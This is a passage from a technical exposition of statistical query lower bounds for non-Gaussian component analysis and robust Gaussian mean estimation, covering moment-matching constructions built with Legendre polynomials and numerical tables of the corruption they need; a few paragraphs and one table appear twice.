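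5. Multiply by r(Y) and average over Y. By step 1 only equal indices survive, so E[r(Y)·r(Z)] is the sum of aᵢ²·cosⁱθ over all i ≥ m + 1. Since |cos θ| is at most 1, each |cosⁱθ| is at most |cos θ|^(m+1). The sum is therefore at most |cos θ|^(m+1) times the sum of the aᵢ², which is χ²(A, N(0, 1)).

Diakonikolas and colleagues base the proof on the projection of P_v onto v′, which is a copy of A blurred by Gaussian noise. By step 4, its coefficients are aᵢ·cosⁱθ, so its chi-squared divergence from N(0, 1) is at most (v·v′)^(2(m+1))·χ²(A, N(0, 1)). This bound explains why random projections look Gaussian. Blurring weakens fine detail (the terms with large i) far more than coarse detail, which matching moments has already removed.

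The paper then applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which gives the same bound as step 5 but not the exact sum. In the two-group example, a₄² is about 0.11, so at an overlap of 0.01 the true correlation is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, while the lemma's bound is 8.4 × 10⁻⁹.

### Exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions

At most d directions can be perpendicular to one another, but far more fit if we allow small overlaps. For any constant c between 0 and 1/2, there are 2^Ω(d^c) unit vectors whose pairwise overlaps are all at most of order d^(c−1/2).

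Choosing the vectors at random proves this. Two random unit vectors have an overlap above t in absolute value with probability at most 2·exp(−dt²/2). Among s random vectors there are fewer than s²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs with an overlap above t is less than s²·exp(−dt²/2). If s is at most exp(dt²/4), this expectation is below 1, so some choice of s vectors has no such pair. Setting t = d^(c−1/2) gives exp(d^(2c)/4) vectors, more than the statement requires.

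We apply the query lower bound with N(0, I) as the reference and one P_v for each chosen direction. By the correlation lemma, γ = t^(m+1)·χ²(A, N(0, 1)) and β = χ²(A, N(0, 1)). If no solution is correct for two of the P_v, the statistical dimension is at least s − 1. With γ′ = γ, an SQ algorithm needs at least about s·t^(m+1) queries at tolerance √(2γ). The chi-squared divergence cancels from the number of queries but remains in the tolerance.

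With t = d^(c−1/2), this is the generic lower bound of Diakonikolas and colleagues. If d is at least a sufficiently large power of m, which depends on c, every SQ algorithm that learns P_v for an unknown v needs either

- at least 2^Ω(d^(c/2)) queries, which is at least d^(m+1), or
- a query with tolerance finer than O(d)^(−(m+1)(1/4−c/2)) · √χ²(A, N(0, 1)).

For small c and a moderate χ², the tolerance is close to d^(−(m+1)/4), and simulating one such answer takes about d^((m+1)/2) samples. If m grows with d, this number grows faster than any fixed power of d. A proof that no polynomial-time SQ algorithm exists therefore requires an A whose number of matched moments grows with d.

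### The bound for d = 10,000 and m = 3

In 10,000 dimensions, with the typical overlap of 0.01, m = 3 and χ² near 1, the correlation is about 0.01⁴ = 10⁻⁸, the same γ as in the earlier numerical case. Answering one query at the matching tolerance of about 10⁻⁴ therefore takes about 10⁸ samples. The brute-force search needs about 10,000 samples in all, up to a constant factor.

A simple test that detects the existence of a hidden direction, without searching for it, shows that 10⁸ is the right order. Under N(0, I), the squared length ‖x‖² has variance 2d = 20,000. Under P_v, replacing one Gaussian coordinate with a draw from the two-group A lowers this variance by 1.62, the difference between the fourth moments. The relative change is 1.62/20,000, or about 8 × 10⁻⁵. The variance can be measured with a single query about (‖x‖² − d)², cut off at a large value. With about 3 × 10⁸ samples, the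 sampling error shrinks to the size of this change.

*SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea to more moments. For every odd m, it constructs a symmetric A that matches m moments. One query about ‖x‖² detects this A at a tolerance of order d^(−(m+1)/4). So, apart from the small loss through c, no better exponent in the generic bound can hold for all A.

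That loss matters at d = 10,000 because the figure of 10⁸ comes from a typical pair, while the theorem depends on the worst pair in a huge family. If no overlap may exceed 0.01, the random choice above guarantees hardly any directions. Allowing overlaps up to 0.15 gives about 3 × 10²⁴ directions but raises the correlation to about 5 × 10⁻⁴. An SQ algorithm for the two-group example then needs about 10²¹ queries, unless its queries take more than about 1,200 samples each to answer. The pairwise bound does not cover the range between 1,200 samples and the length test's 3 × 10⁸. The loss shrinks as d grows. In about 2.8 million dimensions, the same argument gives 10³⁰ directions with no overlap above 0.01.

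### What to check before using the bound

Anyone who applies the generic bound to a new problem has to supply A and check four conditions.

The moments of A must match the Gaussian's closely. If the mean of A is 0.01 instead of 0, then a₁ = 0.01, and at an overlap of 0.01 this adds a₁²·cos θ = 10⁻⁶ to the correlation, a hundred times the 10⁻⁸ from the fourth-order term. The mean would have to be within about 0.001 of 0 for its contribution to be as small as the fourth-order term. An error in a higher moment matters less because it is multiplied by a higher power of the overlap. The 2024 paper allows for such errors. If the average under A of every polynomial of degree at most m and Gaussian mean square 1 is within ν of its Gaussian value, the lower bound still holds for tolerances somewhat above ν.

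The divergence χ²(A, N(0, 1)) must be finite, and preferably small. It is infinite if A puts positive probability on a single point or includes a Gaussian component of variance 2 or more, however small its weight. A large finite value can also make the bound useless. If A puts one per cent of its mass in a Gaussian of variance 1 centred at 5, then χ² is at least 0.01²·e²⁵ − 1, or about 7 million. At m = 3 and an overlap of 0.01, the lemma's limit on the correlation rises from about 10⁻⁸ to 0.07, which would allow tolerances that a few samples can achieve.

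Most of this damage comes from how step 5 bounds the sum. The distant lump's large coefficients have i near 25, and the lemma multiplies them by 0.01⁴ when the true factor is about 0.01²⁵. In the exact sum, the lump alone contributes only about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸. With this sharper value for γ, the large χ² affects only β. It therefore reduces the number of queries by a fixed factor, which matters little when the family is exponentially large. This fix fails when χ² is infinite, because β is then infinite too and the guaranteed number of queries is zero.

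The dimension must be large compared with m. The guaranteed number of queries is about s·t^(m+1), and if m is too large, the factor t^(m+1) cancels the exponential size of the family. No argument could remove this condition entirely, because a brute-force search over 2^O(d) directions always works. *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* gives an explicit sufficient condition, d ≥ ((m+1)·log d)^(2/c). With natural logarithms, m = 3 and c = 1/4, this holds only when d is at least about 5 × 10¹⁷, although the direct calculation above already gives a strong query bound at d = 10,000.

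Finally, different directions must have different solutions. If A is so close to N(0, 1) that N(0, I) is an acceptable answer for every P_v, an algorithm can return N(0, I) without making a query. When the task is to learn P_v to within a given total variation distance, Diakonikolas and colleagues require any two distributions whose directions have an overlap of at most 1/8 to be more than twice that distance apart. In robust mean estimation, P_v must also be a corrupted version of a Gaussian with mean δv, and δ must be large enough that no single estimate is accurate for two of these means.

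### Removing the chi-squared condition

Moment matching is necessary, but the chi-squared condition is an artifact of the proof. Diakonikolas, Kane, Ren and Sun removed it in 2024 by analyzing one query at a time instead of the correlations within a family of distributions.

The paper shows that, for any fixed query h with values between −1 and 1 and a direction v chosen at random, the average of h under P_v is very close to its average under N(0, I), except with probability 2^(−d^Ω(c)). An oracle can therefore answer every query with the Gaussian average, as in the proof of the query lower bound. These answers are very likely to be permitted for P_v too, unless the algorithm makes exponentially many queries.

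The averages can be compared by expanding h in Hermite polynomials of d variables. The coefficients of degree k form an array T_k with dᵏ entries. The difference between the two averages is a sum over k of aₖ times the inner product of T_k with the array of all products of k coordinates of v. Terms up to degree m vanish as before. Since h is bounded by 1, the squares of its coefficients add up to at most 1. A fixed array of that size typically has a small inner product with the array of products for a random v, at most of order d^(−k/4) when k is small. The bound on the query thus serves much of the purpose that the finite χ² served in the original proof.

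The coefficients aₖ could still be very large, or fail to exist, if A has heavy tails. The proof therefore truncates A at a distance B slightly below d^(1/4). For even m, the m-th moment of A matches that of a Gaussian, so only a fraction of order B^(−m) of A's probability mass lies beyond B. Discarding this mass changes the average of any query by little more than d^(−m/4). After truncation, aₖ grows roughly like B^(k−m) for moderate k above m. The inner products shrink faster than this, so the first terms dominate the sum.

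If A has mass at single points, the infinite sum over k need not converge to the average of h under P_v. The proof therefore stops the sum at a very high degree and bounds the remainder of h separately. It averages P_v over all directions v, which gives a rotationally symmetric distribution with finite χ² divergence from N(0, I), even if A is discrete. Because this divergence is finite and the remainder has a tiny mean square under N(0, I), the remainder's average under the mixture is also tiny. Its average under P_v can therefore be large for only very few v.

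This bound holds for tolerances down to about d^(−m/4), for even m that are small compared with d. The original bound reaches about d^(−(m+1)/4), so removing the condition weakens the exponent slightly. The two-group example matches three moments, so we have to take m = 2, and the smallest tolerance covered rises from about 1/d to about 1/√d. The new bound also applies to discrete A, although for some of these an algorithm outside the SQ model finds v quickly. Robust mean estimation does not need the extension, because its A has finite χ².

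C² is 4.6, close to 5, so a₃ is nearly zero. It is slightly negative, which moves the correction outwards a little, where each unit of mass has more effect on the mean. The corruption is 0.0032, slightly less than the 0.0035 for m = 1. It is smaller because C happens to be near √5, and this advantage disappears as δ shrinks.

The table gives the corruption as a multiple of δ, with C = √ln(1/δ). The m = 5 column also uses the coefficient a₅ = −(165δ/(16C²))·(1 − 14/C² + 63/C⁴), which comes from the same formula. The benchmark to improve on is 0.40.

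| δ | C | m = 1 | m = 3 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 2.15 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 1.15 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 3.03 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.72 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 10⁻¹² | 5.26 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 8.31 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.34 |

For m = 3, apart from the accidental first row, the saving stays under ten per cent until δ is well below 10⁻⁶. It reaches about a fifth at 10⁻¹² and a little under half at 10⁻³⁰. For m = 5, there is no worthwhile saving at 10⁻¹², and only 15 per cent even at 10⁻³⁰. Stretching the interval as far as positivity allows helps somewhat (at 10⁻¹² the m = 5 figure drops from 0.42 to about 0.36), but the pattern is the same. The construction describes how the corruption behaves as δ tends to zero, and I would not draw practical advice from it for realistic contamination rates, which are far above 10⁻³⁰.

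## Building a corrupted Gaussian whose moments look clean

To apply the generic bound to robust mean estimation, we need a corrupted version A of N(δ, 1) whose first m moments equal those of N(0, 1). If A is within total variation distance ε of N(δ, 1), then P_v is within ε of N(δv, I), because the two are identical in every direction perpendicular to v. An adversary allowed ε corruption can therefore supply data from P_v when the true mean is δv. For a given ε, a larger δ gives a larger lower bound on the error of fast algorithms.

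From here on, "the corruption" means the total variation distance between A and N(δ, 1). The simplest A is N(0, 1), which matches every moment with a corruption of δ/√(2π), or about 0.40δ. But then P_v is N(0, I) for every v, so no algorithm can find v, however long it runs. Setting this corruption equal to ε gives a δ of about 2.5ε, which is the limit that holds for every estimator. To separate fast algorithms from slow ones, A must match many moments with a corruption well below 0.40δ.

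### The definition of A

Diakonikolas and colleagues leave N(δ, 1) unchanged outside an interval [−C, C] and add a polynomial inside it. With G for the density of N(0, 1),

A(x) = G(x − δ) + p(x) for |x| ≤ C, and A(x) = G(x − δ) for |x| > C.

The polynomial p has degree at most m and makes up exactly the difference in moments:

Adding p(x) to the shifted Gaussian density G(x − δ) on [−C, C] gives a function whose moments up to order m match those of G if ∫ p(x)·xⁱ dx over [−C, C] = ∫ (G(x) − G(x − δ))·xⁱ dx over the whole line, for i = 0, 1, …, m.

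The condition for i = 0 makes p integrate to zero, so A has total mass 1. The other conditions make A's first m moments match those of N(0, 1). Together they are m + 1 linear equations for the m + 1 coefficients of p, and they have exactly one solution. If two polynomials satisfied them, their difference q would integrate to zero against every power up to xᵐ, so ∫ q² = 0 and q is zero.

So the moments match by construction. The proof must still show that A is a probability density, since p could make it negative, and that p is small enough to count as a mild corruption. Both properties depend on C, which the paper sets to about √ln(1/δ).

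### Matching the mean by hand

For m = 1, write p(x) = b + cx. The integral of p over [−C, C] is 2Cb, so b = 0. The integral of x·p(x) is 2cC³/3, and it must equal −δ, the difference between the two means. Hence

p(x) = −3δx/(2C³).

This lowers the density on the right half of the interval and raises it on the left half. It moves a mass of 3δ/(4C), half the integral of |p|, by an average distance of 4C/3, which produces the required shift of δ. In a wider interval the mass moves further, so less of it has to move.

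For δ = 0.01, C is √ln(100) ≈ 2.15 and the corruption is 0.0035, only slightly less than the 0.0040 needed to replace N(δ, 1) with N(0, 1). For δ = 10⁻¹², C is about 5.26 and the corruption is 0.14δ, compared with 0.40δ for complete replacement. An adversary limited to corruption ε can therefore hide a shift of about 7ε from anyone who looks only at the mean, whereas complete replacement hides 2.5ε.

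N(δ, 1) has second moment 1 + δ², and the linear p doesn't change it because p is odd. Going from m = 1 to m = 2 therefore adds only a term of order δ² to p.

### How wide the interval can be

The linear correction requires too much corruption when C is too small. With C = 1 and δ = 0.01, it moves 0.0075 of the mass, nearly twice as much as complete replacement. It moves less than replacement only when C exceeds 3√(2π)/4, or about 1.88. If C = √ln(1/δ), δ must be below about 0.03.

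If C is too large, the density p becomes negative. At x = C the linear correction subtracts 3δ/(2C²), which shrinks slowly as C grows, while the Gaussian density there falls like exp(−C²/2). For δ = 0.01 and C = 5, the Gaussian density at x = C is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and the correction subtracts 6 × 10⁻⁴.

The paper's choice of C = √ln(1/δ) avoids this by a wide margin. It makes exp(−C²/2) exactly √δ, so the Gaussian density at the edge is about 0.4√δ, far larger than a correction of order δ. For δ = 10⁻¹², the density there is 4 × 10⁻⁷ and the correction is 5 × 10⁻¹⁴.

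C could be larger, since the density stays non-negative until C is roughly √(2·ln(1/δ)). Using that value would cut the corruption by a factor of about √2. For m = 1 and δ = 0.01, the largest permitted C is 3.39, and the corruption drops to 0.0022. For δ = 10⁻¹², the largest C is 7.8, and the corruption is 0.096δ. These gains affect only the constants, and the proof ignores them.

Other corruptions can hide a larger shift in the mean than a polynomial correction does. At ε = 0.01, an adversary who reflects the top 1% of a Gaussian to the other side moves the mean by 0.053, while a linear correction on the widest permitted interval hides a shift of only about 0.038. The advantage of polynomials is that the same construction and estimates work for every m.

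### Legendre polynomials

For larger m, solving the moment equations directly gives unwieldy formulas. The proof uses Legendre polynomials instead, which do for an interval what Hermite polynomials did for the Gaussian in the correlation lemma. They are polynomials L₀, L₁, L₂, … on [−1, 1], where L_k has degree k and takes the value 1 at t = 1, and the integral of LᵢLⱼ is zero whenever i ≠ j. The first four, which Fungrim's *Legendre polynomials* (an online table of formulas) lists with several others, are

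1, t, (3t² − 1)/2 and (5t³ − 3t)/2.

The proof needs a few of their properties.

- The integral of L_k² over [−1, 1] is 2/(2k + 1). *Special Functions*, an online text, proves this by reducing the integral to one of (1 − x²)ᵏ.
- L_k contains only even powers if k is even, and only odd powers if k is odd.
- |L_k(t)| is at most 1 on [−1, 1] and at most (4|t|)ᵏ outside it.
- An explicit formula, equivalent to the one in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Legendre polynomials*, is L_k(t) = 2⁻ᵏ · Σ (−1)ⁱ · binom(k, i) · binom(2k − 2i, k) · t^(k−2i), where i runs from 0 to k/2, rounded down.

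Stretching the interval to [−C, C] turns L_k(t) into L_k(x/C), and we can write

p(x) = a₀L₀(x/C) + a₁L₁(x/C) + … + a_m L_m(x/C).

To extract a_k, multiply by L_k(x/C) and integrate over [−C, C]. Only the k-th term survives, and it gives a_k·2C/(2k + 1). This must equal the integral of p(x)·L_k(x/C). Since L_k(x/C) is a combination of powers up to xᵏ, the moment conditions fix that integral before we know p:

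a_k = (2k + 1)/(2C) · ∫ (G(x) − G(x − δ))·L_k(x/C) dx, over the whole line.

Each coefficient is now an explicit Gaussian integral, and raising m adds new coefficients without changing the old ones.

### The bound on the coefficients

Diakonikolas and colleagues show that |a_k| is at most of order δk^(3/2)/C² by expanding L_k in powers and bounding each term.

1. By Taylor's theorem, G(x) − G(x − δ) equals −δxG(x) plus a remainder of order δ². Inside [−C, C] the remainder contributes O(δ²) to the integral, because |L_k| is at most 1 there. Outside, L_k grows at most like (4|x|/C)ᵏ, and the Gaussian tail outweighs this growth as long as k is small compared with C². After the factor in front, the remainder adds O(δ²k/C) to a_k. Since δ is about exp(−C²), we can neglect it.

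2. For even k, the product L_k(x/C)·xG(x) is odd and integrates to zero. Even coefficients are therefore only of order δ². The exact value of a₂, for example, is −15δ²/(4C³), and a₀ is zero.

3. For odd k, expand L_k in powers. The factor x turns the term in x^(2j−1) into one in x^(2j), whose Gaussian average is 1·3·5⋯(2j − 1).

4. Now bound the size of that term. The first binomial coefficient times 2⁻ᵏ is at most 1/√k. The second is at most (2k)^(2j−1)/(2j − 1)!. The Gaussian average cancels the odd factors of this factorial and leaves 2·4·6⋯(2j − 2), or 2^(j−1)·(j − 1)!, in the denominator. Altogether the term is at most (1/√k)·(2k/C)^(2j−1)/(2^(j−1)·(j − 1)!).

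5. Summing over j gives an exponential series, so the integral of L_k(x/C)·xG(x) is at most (2√k/C)·exp(2k²/C²) in absolute value.

6. Multiplying by δ(2k + 1)/(2C), and using 2k + 1 ≤ 3k, gives |a_k| ≤ 3δ·k^(3/2)/C² · exp(2k²/C²), up to the negligible remainder.

For k up to C, the exponential is at most the constant e², and the claim follows. The bound is useless once k is much larger than C, but within its range it has the right power of k. When C is large compared with k, L_k(x/C) is nearly a straight line where the Gaussian has most of its mass, so a_k is close to −δ(2k + 1)/(2C²) times the slope of L_k at zero. For odd k, that slope is of order √k.

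### Corruption, positivity and chi-squared divergence

The corruption is half the integral of |p|. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the integral of |L_k(x/C)| over [−C, C] is at most 2C/√(2k + 1). The k-th term of p therefore contributes at most |a_k|·C/√(2k + 1) to the corruption, which is of order δk/C. Adding the terms up to m shows that the total variation distance between A and N(δ, 1) is

O(δm²/C) = O(δm²/√log(1/δ)).

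This bound is nontrivial only when m² is below C, that is, when m is below about ln(1/δ)^(1/4). For larger m, N(0, 1) already satisfies it, as the paper notes. The fourth root grows extremely slowly as δ shrinks, and is only 2.3 at δ = 10⁻¹².

Part of the m² factor comes from summing absolute values term by term. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to p as a whole bounds the corruption by √(C/2) · √(∫ p²), and by orthogonality ∫ p² is the sum of 2C·a_k²/(2k + 1). The coefficient bound then gives O(δm^(3/2)/C), though the published theorem uses the weaker bound with m².

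To show that A is positive, we first bound p. Since |L_k| ≤ 1, |p(x)| ≤ |a₀| + … + |a_m|, which is of order δm^(5/2)/C². This is at most of order δ because m² ≤ C. On [−C, C], G(x − δ) is smallest at x = −C, and the paper chooses C = √ln(1/δ) − δ to make this minimum √δ/√(2π). For small δ, the minimum is far larger than |p(x)|, so A is positive everywhere, and |p| is also smaller than G throughout [−C, C].

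The difference A − G is the sum of G(x − δ) − G(x) and p, so χ²(A, N(0, 1)) is at most 2χ²(N(δ, 1), N(0, 1)) + 2∫ p²/G. The divergence χ²(N(δ, 1), N(0, 1)) is exp(δ²) − 1, about δ². Since |p|/G is at most 1, the integral is at most ∫ |p|, which is O(δ). Hence χ²(A, N(0, 1)) = O(δ).

That overestimates the divergence. For m = 1 and δ = 10⁻¹², the true value is about 3 × 10⁻²¹, because p is far smaller than G even at the edges of the interval. A small divergence strengthens the lower bound by extending it to finer tolerances. The density of A jumps slightly at each end of the interval, but the correlation lemma doesn't require smoothness.

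### Matching three moments

The third moment of N(δ, 1) is 3δ + δ³, and that of N(0, 1) is zero. If we drop terms of order δ² and higher, the formula for the coefficients gives

a₁ = −3δ/(2C²) and a₃ = (21δ/(4C²))·(1 − 5/C²).

The first is the m = 1 correction again. The factor 1 − 5/C² arises because the linear correction changes the third moment by −3δC²/5, while the change needed is −3δ. If C² = 5, the two are equal and a₃ vanishes. If C² is larger, the linear correction overshoots. At δ = 10⁻¹², where C² = 27.6, it leaves a third moment of about −13.6δ, several times larger in magnitude than the original 3δ and opposite in sign.

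The cubic term has to undo this. For δ = 10⁻¹², writing t = x/C,

p(x) = (δ/C²)·(10.75t³ − 7.95t).

On the right, p is negative up to t = 0.86 (x = 4.5) and positive beyond, and on the left the signs reverse. The adversary therefore moves mass from the near right to the near left, which lowers the mean, and from the far left to the far right, which mainly affects the third moment but raises the mean a little. Because the two shifts in the mean partly cancel, the adversary has to move more mass than in the linear case. Half the integral of |p| is 0.31δ, so matching three moments instead of one more than doubles the corruption and removes most of the reduction from 0.40δ.

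The mismatch has moved to the fifth moment, which is about 105δ instead of zero. This is larger than the original δ, but in d dimensions it is spread over d⁵ products of coordinates instead of d coordinates.

For δ = 0.01, C² is 4.6, close to 5, so a₃ is nearly zero. Its slightly negative value moves the correction outwards a little, where each unit of mass has more effect on the mean. The corruption comes to 0.0032, slightly less than the 0.0035 for m = 1. This is because C happens to be near √5, and it doesn't last as δ shrinks.

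The table gives the corruption as a multiple of δ, with C = √ln(1/δ) throughout. The m = 5 column also uses the coefficient a₅ = −(165δ/(16C²))·(1 − 14/C² + 63/C⁴), from the same formula. The benchmark for these multiples is 0.40.

| δ | C | m = 1 | m = 3 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 2.15 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 1.15 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 3.03 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.72 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 10⁻¹² | 5.26 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
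| 10⁻³⁰ | 8.31 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.34 |

For m = 3, apart from the accidental first row, the saving is still under 10 per cent at δ = 10⁻⁶. It reaches about a fifth at 10⁻¹² and a little under half at 10⁻³⁰. For m = 5 there is no saving at 10⁻¹² and only 15 per cent at 10⁻³⁰. Stretching the interval as far as positivity allows helps somewhat, lowering the m = 5 figure at 10⁻¹² from 0.42 to about 0.36, but the pattern is the same. At realistic values of δ, which are far larger than 10⁻³⁰, matching several moments this way gives an adversary almost no advantage over plain replacement. The construction matters for the limit as δ tends to zero.

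### Why the saving shrinks as m grows

When C is much larger than m, the corruption settles at a multiple of δ/C that depends only on m. The multiple is 0.75 for m = 1, 1.94 for m = 3 and 3.31 for m = 5. It grows much more slowly than m², which increases by a factor of 25 from m = 1 to m = 5.

The growth comes from how closely p can approximate G(x) − G(x − δ), the difference that would turn N(δ, 1) into N(0, 1) if added in full. If almost none of the Gaussian's mass lies outside [−C, C], the formula for a_k makes p the best mean-square approximation to this difference on the interval among polynomials of degree m. The difference is concentrated within a few units of zero, and near the middle of the interval a polynomial of degree m can only reproduce features wider than about C/m. While C/m is large, p is a blurred copy of the difference and moves less mass over longer distances. Once m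 is comparable to C, p can reproduce the difference, and the corruption returns to about 0.40δ.

This argument is heuristic, but it fits the table, where several entries are close to 0.40. It also suggests that corrections of this kind stop being useful once m reaches about √ln(1/δ), whereas the m² bound guarantees an improvement only for m up to the fourth root of ln(1/δ). In the top right-hand corner of the table, where m is more than twice C, the polynomial must also compensate for the high moments of the tails outside the interval, and the corruption is nearly three times that of plain replacement.

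### When a short interval is enough

Other lower bounds use the same device with the fixed interval [−1, 1]. That interval would be a poor choice here because the settings differ in which changes count toward the adversary's corruption limit.

*List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians* (2017) studies the case where only a minority α of the data is clean and the algorithm may return a short list of candidate means. Its distribution A mixes a share α of a shifted Gaussian with a share 1 − α of a standard Gaussian that carries a polynomial correction on [−1, 1]. The adversary controls all of the larger share, so it can move mass within it freely. The correction only has to stay below the standard Gaussian's density, which is at least 0.24 on that interval.

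In the missing-data problem that Diakonikolas and colleagues studied in 2026, the adversary may delete each point with probability up to ε, where ε is much larger than δ. Using only deletions, it can make the visible data exactly proportional to N(0, 1) on an interval around zero extending to about B = ln(1 + (ε/2)/(1 − ε/2))/δ. For ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.01, B is 10.5, and a Gaussian has less than 10⁻²⁴ of its mass beyond that. The moments already agree except for the tails' contribution, so a tiny polynomial correction on [−1, 1] can make them match. This allows m to be as large as a constant times B²/log B.

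Under total-variation contamination with ε smaller than δ, the adversary cannot change enough probability mass to match the Gaussian over such a range first. The polynomial must therefore offset the whole shift's effect on the moments, and it needs the long interval to do so while changing little mass. To hide an error in the variance instead of the mean, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart add an analogous polynomial on a long interval. For mixtures of narrow Gaussians, they use numerical quadrature to match the moments.

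## The theorem for an unknown mean, and the algorithm that nearly meets it

The polynomial correction gives us the distribution A, and the generic bound limits how quickly an SQ algorithm can find the hidden direction v along which P_v is distributed as A. To get a theorem about estimating the mean, we still have to choose δ.

### Choosing the shift

The corruption that A requires is at most Bδm²/√ln(1/δ) for some constant B, and the adversary has ε to spend. Setting the two equal and solving for δ gives

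δ = K·ε·√ln(1/ε)/m²,

where K is roughly 1/B. (We can write ln(1/ε) for ln(1/δ) because δ and ε differ by a factor of order √ln(1/ε) at most, which hardly changes the logarithm.) For every v, P_v is then within total variation distance ε of N(δv, I). An algorithm for robust mean estimation must therefore return a point near δv when the data come from P_v.

The generic bound also requires that no single estimate be correct for two different directions. If v and v′ have an overlap of at most 1/8, the means δv and δv′ are at least √(2 − 2/8)·δ ≈ 1.32δ apart, so no estimate can be within 0.66δ of both.

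We can do better, because the directions in the family are much closer to perpendicular than that. A point can be within 0.9δ of at most five nearly perpendicular vectors of length δ, and a similar limit holds for any error below δ. Leaving out five members of an exponentially large family does not weaken the result. The argument fails at error δ, because the estimate 0 is then correct for every member.

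Taking c = 1/6 in the generic bound gives the theorem of Diakonikolas and colleagues. Suppose that d is at least a suitable power of log(1/ε). Then every SQ algorithm that estimates the mean to within a small constant times ε√log(1/ε)/m² under total-variation contamination needs either

- at least 2^Ω(d^(1/12)) queries, which is at least d^m, or
- a query with tolerance finer than O(d)^(−m/6).

Simulating one answer at that tolerance takes about d^(m/3) samples. A smaller c raises this to nearly d^((m+1)/2) but weakens the bound on the number of queries. The theorem also drops a factor of √δ that the small chi-squared divergence of A contributes to the tolerance. Keeping that factor would multiply the number of samples per query by about 1/δ.

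The published version instead requires the algorithm to output a distribution close to the corrupted P_v, so the proof needs P_v and P_v′ to be far apart. By the triangle inequality, their distance is at least about 0.53δ − 2ε. This is of order δ only if δ is several times ε, which limits m to a small multiple of log^(1/4)(1/ε). The theorem as printed allows m up to a multiple of √log(1/ε), but this step of the proof does not cover that whole range. The gap does not weaken the result for estimating the mean, because when m exceeds order log^(1/4)(1/ε), the target error is smaller than order ε, which no estimator can achieve.

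### What it costs to beat the filter

We can choose m freely, and a larger m gives a higher lower bound on queries, but only for algorithms with smaller error. If m is a small multiple of log^(1/4)(1/ε), then m² cancels the factor √log(1/ε) and the bound applies to error O(ε). An SQ algorithm with that error needs d^Ω(log^(1/4)(1/ε)) queries, or a tolerance as small as d^(−Ω(log^(1/4)(1/ε))). Relaxing the target from ε to Rε shrinks the exponent in the bound by a factor of √R.

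This settles the open question of 2016 for SQ algorithms, but only because d may grow with 1/ε. If d = 1/ε, a running time polynomial in d and 1/ε is (1/ε)^q for some fixed q. The bound is (1/ε)^Ω(m), which exceeds any such running time once ε is small enough, because m grows without limit as ε shrinks. If d is only a power of log(1/ε), then d^m is smaller than 1/ε, and the bound is compatible with a polynomial running time.

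The same reasoning works for any m that grows, however slowly. Choosing m of order √g shows that an SQ algorithm with error ε√log(1/ε)/g, where g tends to infinity as ε tends to zero, cannot be polynomial. In their add-only paper, Diakonikolas and colleagues accordingly describe the result as ruling out any error asymptotically better than ε√log(1/ε) with polynomially many queries. The lower-bound paper states it for fixed powers of the logarithm, with error ε·log(1/ε)^(1/2−c) requiring an exponent of order log(1/ε)^(c/2).

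So the filter's error has the best possible order among polynomial-time SQ algorithms, but the theorem doesn't rule out improving its constant in polynomial time. Dividing the error by 2, or by 100, corresponds to a fixed m, for which the theorem's lower bound is only a polynomial of higher degree.

### The bound at realistic contamination rates

For each fixed ε, d^(log^(1/4)(1/ε)) is a polynomial in d of small degree. The fourth root of ln(1/ε) is 1.6 at ε = 10⁻³, 2 near 10⁻⁷, 3 near 10⁻³⁵ and 4 near 10⁻¹¹¹. Even without corruption, estimating a mean to within 10⁻⁷ takes about 10¹⁴ samples per dimension, so exponents of 2 or more won't arise in practice.

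An unknown constant multiplies all these figures. The exact corruptions computed for the polynomial construction give a more concrete picture, at least for very small ε. Consider contamination rates around 10⁻¹³:

- No estimator can guarantee an error below about 2.5ε.
- Matching three moments requires a corruption of 0.31δ, so the adversary can hide a shift of 3.2ε. The fourth moment comes almost free, because the even coefficients of the polynomial are only of order δ². An SQ algorithm with error below 3.2ε therefore needs exponentially many queries, or a number of samples per query that grows almost like d^(5/2).
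- Matching two moments requires only 0.14δ, which hides a shift of about 7ε. Here the number of samples per query grows almost like d^(3/2).
- The ordinary filter can be off by about 15ε, if the adversary reflects the most extreme ε of the Gaussian to the other side.

At a contamination rate of one in ten trillion, the strongest of these obstacles applies only to errors between 2.5ε and 3.2ε. For errors between 7ε and 15ε, this construction provides no such obstacle.

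The theorem is also asymptotic in d. With the hidden constant set to 1, the inequality 2^(d^(1/12)) ≥ d² holds only once d reaches about 10²⁷. The threshold is this high mostly because c = 1/6 was chosen for convenience. Counting the directions directly, as in the two-group example, gives large query bounds in much lower dimensions.

### How many moments fix the mean

An algorithm with error O(ε) must use more moments than an adversary can fake. The lower bound shows that the adversary can fake about log^(1/4)(1/ε) moments, and Diakonikolas and colleagues show that it can fake at most about √log(1/ε).

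Their lemma concerns one dimension. Let P be a distribution on the line within total variation distance ε of N(μ, 1), and let δ > ε now stand for the accuracy we want. Set

k = 2⌈ε√ln(1/ε)/δ⌉.

Suppose that, for every t from 1 to k, the t-th moment of P differs from that of N(0, 1) by at most (t−1)!·(δ/ε)^t·ε/t. Then μ is O(δ).

If δ = ε√ln(1/ε), then k = 2. The condition then allows the mean of P to be off by δ and its second moment by δ²/(2ε). This is the filter's relation between a shift in the mean and the variance it adds, so the ordinary filter is the simplest case of the lemma. For δ of order ε, k grows to about 2√ln(1/ε).

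We look for a bounded function whose average reveals the shift, then replace it with a polynomial. We can take μ to be positive and at most 1, since the mean and variance alone are enough for larger shifts. Suppose, for a contradiction, that μ ≥ L²δ for a large constant L.

1. Consider the average of sin(ωx) with the low frequency ω = Lε/μ. Under N(0, 1) it is zero by symmetry. Under N(μ, 1) it equals exp(−ω²/2)·sin(ωμ), which is close to ωμ = Lε.

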